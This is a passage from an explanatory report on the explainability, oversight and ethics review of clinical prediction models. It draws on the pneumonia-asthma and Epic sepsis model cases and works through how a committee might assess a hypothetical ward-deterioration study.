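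Developers intervene by changing the model itself, which is easier when the model is interpretable. Caruana and colleagues could correct the asthma fault by setting the contribution of asthma to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. They had adjusted each curve to average zero across the training patients, so removing one did not change the average prediction. A neural network has no separate part for asthma that a doctor could identify and change.

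Choosing the new value is harder. If it is set to zero, the model treats patients with asthma like everyone else, even though, without intensive treatment, they are in more danger than other patients. The records cannot show how much more, because the hospitals had treated these patients intensively. Other inputs may also carry part of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves can change if someone removes an input and retrains the model, because the inputs are correlated.

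The repair could make the model look less accurate, because a test on the old records would count a higher predicted risk for patients with asthma as an error. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under existing care, and needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Someone would have to understand both the model and its purpose to see why the repair should be kept, since accuracy alone would favor reversing it.

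### Investigating a failure

Suppose a patient on the ward dies after the model gave her a low score all night. The hospital would want to know whether her blood test reached the model on time, whether the score came close to the threshold, and whether a nurse saw a warning and dismissed it. It could find these answers in the log, if there is one, but not in an explanation of the low score.

Logs also make later explanations possible. If the hospital has saved the exact inputs and the company has kept that version of the model, investigators can rerun it, changing one reading at a time to see what would have triggered a warning. They can also use an explanation method that did not exist when the patient died. Nobody can check whether the three reasons on the screen were true if the hospital saved only those reasons.

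The failure of the sepsis system shows how much people can find out from stored records alone. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, and the system missed 1,709 of these cases, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that only 12% of the alerts were right, or about seven false alarms for every correct alert. The system's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in the documentation from its maker, Epic.

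Some of the gap came from a disagreement about when sepsis begins. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Explaining the model's alerts could not have settled this disagreement, which was about what the model should have been predicting.

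More disclosure would have helped, though. The first version of the system was a form of logistic regression, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). People can often follow such a model, so secrecy was probably a greater obstacle than complexity. The system's inputs included antibiotics, which the study lists among the likely reasons for its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning after the order gives her little new information. Anyone with a list of the inputs could have raised this problem without an explanation of any individual alert. They would still have needed the patients' records to discover that the system missed two thirds of cases.

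### Understanding a system without being able to stop it

Knowing about a fault is not enough to correct it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis system. Some may have had good reasons to keep it, because it did much better at some hospitals than at others. But doctors and nurses at these organisations who had read the research could not replace the system by themselves.

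The nurse in the ward study might likewise have a faithful, plain explanation and almost no control. Suppose the screen correctly shows that the model raised a false alarm because of the make of the monitor. She understands at once that the model is wrong, but she can only dismiss the warning, and it returns an hour later. Only the company can change the model, and only the hospital's IT department can turn it off. She would have much more control, even without the explanation, if the protocol gave her a way to silence the warning for that patient and a person to call who could suspend the model.

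Staff also need to feel entitled to disagree with the AI. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 participants worried that AI would make errors while appearing certain. One consultant surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident wrong answer. Listing three clinical reasons under a warning could make this worse, because the junior doctor would have to dispute the reasons as well as the score.

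Even the people in charge may find it hard to stop a system once a hospital depends on it. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have tested both versions of the sepsis model without sending alerts to staff, but the hospitals were relying on the models for patient care. Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reports that Singh wanted more models that hospitals could easily validate and turn off if they proved useless. In the ward study, turning off the model safely would require another way to watch the patients, such as the checks that nurses made before the model was introduced.

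### Controlling a system that nobody can explain

Hospitals can control an opaque model in many ways that do not depend on explanations. One example is the second version of the sepsis system, which is harder to follow than the first because it combines many decision trees. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. The developers had also addressed known problems with the old version, and each site had adjusted the new one to its own past patients, so these results do not show that opacity improved it. If better predictions led to better care, which the study did not test, patients were better off with the less readable model.

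Each hospital can also set the score at which the sepsis model sends an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Michigan could find this out by testing the model on its own patients, even without knowing why their scores were lower.

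Another form of control is to limit when people use the model. The company advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count result is not yet available, because early tests showed these scores varied too much. Staff can follow this rule without understanding the scores. However, between 9.8% and 30.1% of the patients with sepsis met the definition of the disease before they had any usable score, so a hospital that adopts the rule has to look after those patients in some other way.

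False alarms remained a problem with the new version. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing further alerts for a time after each one. In their simulation, an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. A long pause could also be risky. If a nurse correctly dismissed a false alarm at midnight and the patient deteriorated at four, an eight-hour pause would suppress the second alert.

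Monitoring can reveal a problem without revealing its cause. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a surge in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began. Counting alerts would have revealed the surge, but not whether the model was failing under unusual conditions or responding correctly to very sick patients. The hospitals could have compared the alerts with the patients' outcomes to find out, and a faithful explanation might have given them an earlier clue.

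Human override also works outside medicine. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese rules require ride-hailing and food delivery platforms to include a human override in their algorithms, so that the algorithms do not exploit workers. A dispatcher could cancel an impossible delivery deadline without knowing how the software set it.

All of this depends heavily on good testing, and the design of a test can change its result. The ward model gives a new score every hour, so researchers could judge it by each patient's highest score or by every score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for the new sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. By patient, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of the patients flagged had sepsis. By individual prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of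 the positive predictions were right. The prediction-level figures are closer to what a nurse experiences when deciding whether to respond to a warning.

Explanations can also sometimes reveal errors that external validation misses. The pneumonia model would probably have passed validation at any hospital that treated patients with asthma aggressively, and some X-ray shortcuts worked in new hospitals as well as old ones. The ability to override the models would have helped only if someone had noticed the errors. An interpretable model is more useful when errors are hard to notice. Staff can still see a ward patient who deteriorates without a warning, but doctors following the pneumonia model would have sent patients with asthma home and might never have learned that the low scores were wrong.

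## How can an ethics committee judge a study's explainability?

Aucouturier and Grinbaum, who train ethics committee members in France and South Africa, report in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (2025) that committees do not systematically evaluate explainability. The paper gives no figures, but it finds that reviews of AI studies still concentrate on consent and privacy. A committee can do better without becoming expert in machine learning, but it needs specific questions and must know what a good answer looks like.

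### What committees do now and what they lack

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) draws on published literature, workshops with 42 people from AI research institutions and eight interviews with experts. It describes committees that lack the money, expertise and training to deal with AI. Members are often unpaid volunteers, who may not have time to review a whole application. Committees usually examine a study once, before it starts, although many harms of AI research appear later.

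WHO gave a similar account in 2026. A committee may have nobody who understands the methods and no money to consult someone who does. Computer scientists who are new to health research may write protocols that members find hard to follow. Some committees have too many studies to review and resort to ticking boxes. Committees often neglect follow-up reviews, which could catch problems that appear later, because they lack resources. WHO cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's report for several of these points, so WHO's account only partly confirms the earlier findings.

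*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which is separate from the university's ethics committee. Researchers could not receive money from a large AI grant programme until a panel of academics had considered their project's risks to society. Across 35 small grant proposals, the panel most often raised harms to particular groups (11 proposals), followed by misuse of the technology and the involvement of affected people in its design (8 each). The panel never raised research transparency, which included helping people to interpret a model, although the researchers had mentioned it in three of their own statements.

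The panel's job was to look for harm to society, so an ethics committee might have behaved differently. But even the panel's computer scientists, doctors and philosophers did not bring up the subject.

The panel did ask good questions about how models would behave. One project planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. Panel members pointed out that it could succeed by concentrating on students already likely to stay, at the expense of those likely to drop out. To see this, they needed only a clear statement of the system's goal, not its code.

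Of the 35 lead researchers, 23 answered a survey. All 23 were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. But in interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four people could name a specific change. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied for the grant because of the review, so the survey results may be too favorable. Researchers most consistently asked for more guidance. One engineer found it very difficult to look for flaws in their own project and wanted specific questions, such as whether the system discriminates on a protected characteristic.

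Committees can get outside help. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, report on a workshop at the University of Oxford where researchers and committee members suggested a list of specialists who could give quick advice. A specialist on call would cost much less than one on every committee. Participants also thought that the existing principles of research ethics still worked for AI, and some warned against reviewing a study more strictly just because it used AI. These are the views of people at one university. For countries with little AI research, WHO suggests a single national or regional committee.

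Language models are a less promising source of help. WHO describes a study in which four general-purpose models gave appropriate information about informed consent but did less well at identifying risks to participants, the task with which a committee without AI expertise most needs help. A committee member who pastes a protocol into a commercial chatbot could also leak a company's confidential information.

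### When the model is secret

According to WHO, companies may avoid ethics review because they fear having to reveal their intellectual property. But a committee can often learn what it needs without seeing the code. The company behind the ward model, for example, could supply a list of the model's inputs, its definition of deterioration, a description of the patients in its training records, its version number and the method that selects the three reasons.

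The reasons can also be tested without the code, as long as the company permits the model to be run on altered cases. If the company refuses, an independent specialist could run the tests on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement must leave the specialist free to tell the committee if the reasons are false, so the committee should read it first. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that many companies use strict non-disclosure agreements to control how outside experts take part in the companies' own ethics committees.

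A company may reasonably limit who sees its evidence, but a committee that sees none of it cannot judge the risk. The committee should treat missing information as unknown rather than assume that a reputable company has done the tests.

### When the model changes after approval

Even a thorough review can soon be out of date. Participants in the Oxford workshop noted that the best technique for a study may change between approval and the start of the research. They suggested periodic reviews, and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reviewing high-risk AI research at several stages.

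A practice protocol that Aucouturier and Grinbaum use in training shows how difficult this can be. In it, a group of European hospitals wants to build a model that finds early signs of breast cancer. Each hospital analyses its own scans and sends updates to a central model, which changes in real time. Aucouturier and Grinbaum point out that this makes the model harder to audit and explain. It also means doctors could soon be using a different model from the one the committee approved.

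The ward study can avoid this problem by using one version throughout. Suppose instead that the company retrains the model halfway through, and the three reasons pass a faithfulness test for 90% of warnings from the old version and 60% from the new one. If each version produced half the warnings, the researchers would report 75%, which is wrong for both versions.

If someone finds a dangerous fault, keeping one version would leave it unrepaired. The protocol could therefore allow urgent repairs, provided that the researchers pause the warnings, tell the committee and report results for the two versions separately. They should also report any new alert threshold, explanation method or reference group, and any new equipment that supplies the readings.

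### What published guidance offers

*Guidance for Ethics Committees Reviewing AI and DV* (Pahlevan-Ibrekic, Sokolchik and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition of explainability closest to what a committee needs. This draft was written for a working group of the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing. ("DV" is data visitation, a way of analysing data without giving researchers their own copy.) The definition covers both the transparency of the algorithm and the accuracy of the explanations of its results, which the Chinese and Korean rules do not combine.

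A draft by Pahlevan-Ibrekic and colleagues makes explainability one of several core principles that a study must follow to gain approval. Their discussion of it focuses on whether researchers understand the system in general, can consult its developer, and can find and correct errors. For generative AI, which includes language models, they concede that a committee's efforts might be "somewhat futile" and suggest that it try to understand the algorithm "in broad strokes". Read literally, the draft requires explainability even where its authors doubt that anyone can achieve it. A committee should treat the draft as a source of questions, not as a rule. The draft is also plainly unfinished and still contains a note to add more regulations.

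Aucouturier and Grinbaum's checklist has a chapter on explainability, but its four items mostly concern the people who label training data, the type of learning, the choice of generative model and whether results are reproducible. A committee could answer them all without learning whether an explanation is true. The chapters on human oversight and on staff are more useful for the ward study, because they cover a supervisor's powers and whether the system could impair professionals' judgement. Aucouturier and Grinbaum also warn that a completed checklist can give a false impression of ethical clearance, so they ask trainees to identify the concerns serious enough to stop a study.

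Researchers have their own guidelines on what to write down. WHO summarises four that matter here:

- TRIPOD+AI, for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model
- DECIDE-AI, for the first small clinical studies of systems that support decisions, including their safety and how people use them
- SPIRIT-AI, for the protocols of clinical trials
- CONSORT-AI, for reports of the results of those trials

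SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to an older guideline. According to WHO, only one of these specifically concerns research ethics, and it requires researchers to state whether and how others can access the AI system or its code. The ward researchers could comply by stating that others have no access. CONSORT-AI includes an item on describing any analysis of performance errors. These guidelines make gaps in the evidence easier to see, but the committee has to decide whether a gap matters.

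The review of the ward protocol below has six steps. Published guidance covers the steps on harm, disclosure and protection, and partly covers the steps on who needs to understand the system and whether staff can use it. The demands to justify the explanation method and test its faithfulness are inferences from research on explanations. The sample answers and verdicts are also inferences, and no official body has endorsed them.

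### Who has to understand what, and for which decision?

An answer such as "The explanations will help clinicians to understand and trust the system" would be inadequate because it does not mention any decision that the explanations would help with.

An adequate answer would connect each person with something they have to decide. For example, the nurse needs to know which reading to check first after a warning. The senior doctor needs to know which kinds of patient the model tends to miss, so that she can decide how often staff should check patients who have had no warning. The hospital's equipment manager needs to know which purchases could affect the scores.

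The committee can test such an answer by asking what the person would do differently if the explanation were different. If the researchers say that the nurse will examine every patient the same way, whichever three reasons appear, the reasons serve no purpose on the ward, and the simplest solution is to remove them. The committee would then no longer need to ask whether the reasons are faithful, and could concentrate on the warnings.

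### What harm could a wrong result or a wrong reason do?

Suppose external validation covers 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate. The model flags 30 of those 50, along with 120 patients who do not deteriorate. It misses 20 patients, and only one flag in five is correct. If each false alarm takes five minutes, staff spend ten hours on them. An adequate answer would include figures like these and identify who is harmed, including the patients who wait while a nurse deals with a false alarm.

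It would also consider wrong reasons separately, because they can do harm even when the warning is right. Suppose the model correctly warns about a patient who is bleeding internally, but the screen lists his breathing rate as the main reason when the score came from his falling blood count. The nurse gives him oxygen and waits to see whether his breathing improves. Without the false reason, she might have looked for the bleeding sooner.

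The argument that "the risk is minimal because clinicians make the final decision" is inadequate because it assumes that staff will notice the model's mistakes. In the randomised trial with a deliberately biased model, clinicians often did not. The Stanford panel had a similar problem with researchers who named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The university changed its instructions to require researchers to describe how they would reduce the risk. An ethics committee could require the same.

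### What do the researchers disclose?

The ward researchers might write: "The algorithm is proprietary, but the company has validated it extensively." That leaves the committee with nothing to assess.

An adequate answer would be a two- or three-page description that every member can follow, with technical details in an appendix for a specialist. It would cover the information listed earlier, the model's error rates and the limits of its use. Pahlevan-Ibrekic and colleagues call for systems to operate only under the conditions and for the purposes they were built for. For instance, if the training records contained no pregnant patients, the researchers should say so and say whether the ward will use the model for pregnant patients.

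The committee can check the description of the model by asking a nonscientific member to explain what the model predicts, what information it uses, and whom it has not been tested on. If the member can't, the researchers should rewrite the description. Patients will need a shorter, plainer version in the consent form.

### Which explanation method do they use, and why?

The answer "We use a state-of-the-art explainable AI technique" could describe almost any method. An adequate answer might be: "We use SHAP and compare each patient with 5,000 ordinary patients from this hospital, because nurses need to know what sets this patient apart from others on the ward." The committee would then know what the explanations mean, and a specialist could check whether the method suits that purpose.

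The researchers should also say whether they tried an interpretable model. Suppose a short scoring rule identifies 27 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, while the company's model identifies 30, with the same number of false alarms. Identifying three more patients could be an important benefit, but with only 50 cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The committee could ask for a comparison on more records before it accepts that the hospital needs a black box. If the larger comparison confirmed the difference, that would be a good reason to use the company's model.

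### Is the explanation faithful, and can staff use it?

Researchers often offer the wrong kind of evidence for explainability. For example, a survey in which 92% of nurses found the explanations clear and helpful would show only that the explanations are plausible.

An adequate answer needs evidence about both the model and the staff. For the model, the researchers could randomly select 300 warnings from this hospital's records, alter the readings named on the screen, and report how often the score changed by the predicted amount, within a tolerance they had set in advance. For the staff, they could run simulated cases and compare the decisions nurses make when shown real reasons with those they make when shown scrambled ones.

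If the researchers test only 20 warnings and find no false reasons, that is weak evidence that the method is nearly perfect. A method that gives false reasons for 14% of all warnings would still pass a test of 20 random warnings about one time in twenty. With 300 random warnings, a method that fails for 1% would pass equally often. The selection matters too, because if the company picked the 300 warnings itself, they could have come from its easiest cases.

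The committee should then check which patients the failures affect. Suppose the reasons pass for 285 of 300 patients, or 95%, but all 15 failures are among the 30 patients who have kidney disease. Staff would see false reasons for half of those patients. The hospital could remove the reasons for patients with kidney disease and keep them for everyone else.

Nobody has established what pass rate is high enough. The required rate should depend on the harm identified earlier, so a committee could accept a lower rate for explanations that only engineers will see than for ones a nurse will act on.

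### What protects patients if the system fails?

Letting clinicians override the system at any time protects patients from only some of its failures. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm, but her power to override wouldn't protect the 20 patients the model missed, because no warning appeared for them.

An adequate protocol would keep the ward's ordinary checks at their usual frequency, whatever the model's score. It would name the person who can turn off the warnings at any hour without first asking the company. It would also specify in advance when the hospital will suspend the warnings, for example if the model misses more than half of the first 40 patients who deteriorate. Otherwise, researchers who have spent years on the project would have to decide during the trial how much failure was too much. The protocol would also require a log of every result, including the model's version number.

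### Different verdicts for different studies

Pahlevan-Ibrekic and colleagues suggest asking whether testing a model will affect clinical care and, if so, whether staff can make their decisions without the model. The committee's requirements for the ward study should depend on the answers.

In a study of past records, the researchers would run the model on the records of patients who have already left the hospital. A false explanation from the model could not affect those patients' care, so the committee has little reason to demand proof of faithfulness before the study begins. Refusing approval would be self-defeating, because the study could produce that proof. But the researchers should stop describing the system as explainable until they have tested its explanations. The committee would still review privacy and the use of the records as usual.

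In a silent trial, the model would run on current patients but staff would not see the warnings. WHO describes a similar plan for a tool that identifies bacteria and fungi in microscope images. The researchers would test it in clinical settings without basing any clinical decision on it, and the ethics committee asked how they could make sure of that. In the ward trial, the hospital should hide the warnings in the software and restrict access to the scores, because telling staff to ignore the screen would not be enough.

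The researchers need a plan for their own access too. If a doctor on the team sees a very high score in real time, she may feel obliged to act, and the trial would no longer be silent. The team could avoid this by not reading a patient's scores until the patient has gone home. Patients would still receive their usual care, and nobody yet knows whether the warnings would help them. The committee should also agree with the researchers when to analyse the results, so that a useful model does not go unused longer than necessary.

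A trial in which warnings affect care needs much stronger evidence. The committee should send back the ward protocol because it offers only accuracy figures from the company's own data, gives staff no instructions for responding to a warning, and contains no evidence that the reasons are faithful.

Sending the protocol back could also harm patients, because some will deteriorate unnoticed in the meantime and a good model might have helped them. The committee should therefore tell the researchers what would change its decision. It could ask for external validation, a silent trial of a few months and a clear procedure for responding to warnings. If those results were good but the reasons had failed their test or had not been tested, the hospital could start by showing the warnings without the reasons.

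The researchers might object that nurses will ignore a warning without reasons. They may be right, but false reasons would be a poor way to persuade nurses. Once the reasons had passed their test, the hospital could show them on randomly chosen wards and withhold them on others to find out whether they helped.

| | Past records | Silent trial | Warnings affect care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a false reason harm patients? | No | No, if the warnings stay hidden | Yes |
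| Evidence needed first about the warnings | The company's results | The company's results and a check that the model runs correctly on this hospital's data | External validation and a silent trial at this hospital |
| Evidence needed first about the reasons | None, unless the researchers claim they are accurate | None, but the trial should test them | Faithfulness and simulated use, or removal of the reasons |
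| Verdict on the ward protocol | Approve once the researchers drop the claim that the system is explainable | Approve after changes to hide the warnings, fix the version and test the reasons | Send back |
| Guideline for researchers | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD+AI | DECIDE-AI for a small first study; SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI for a full trial |

### Applying the same questions to interviews

The university team that wants a language model to code its interviews with 40 nurses can answer the same questions much more briefly. Only the researchers and their readers need to understand the coding, to decide whether to believe the findings. No patient's treatment depends on it. A wrong label could still misrepresent what the nurses think, and a nurse could get into trouble if her manager recognised a quotation under the heading "distrusts the warnings".

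The team should disclose the model, the prompt and the company that will receive the transcripts, and should tell the nurses all of this before they agree to take part. An adequate protocol would include a comparison with human coders and the amount of disagreement the team will accept before it codes the interviews by hand. "The model will justify each label" does not adequately explain how the team will check the results. To protect against failure, the team could keep the original transcripts and have a researcher reread every passage it plans to quote.

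On those terms, the committee could approve the study without an explanation of how the language model chose its labels. The general understanding that Pahlevan-Ibrekic and colleagues suggest for generative AI would be enough, since people can check the labels against the transcripts. That verdict would change if the hospital wanted to use the labels to choose nurses for retraining. A single wrong label could then affect a nurse's job, so a person would have to read the whole interview and give the nurse a chance to respond. The nurses would also have to agree to that use, and many might refuse to be interviewed.
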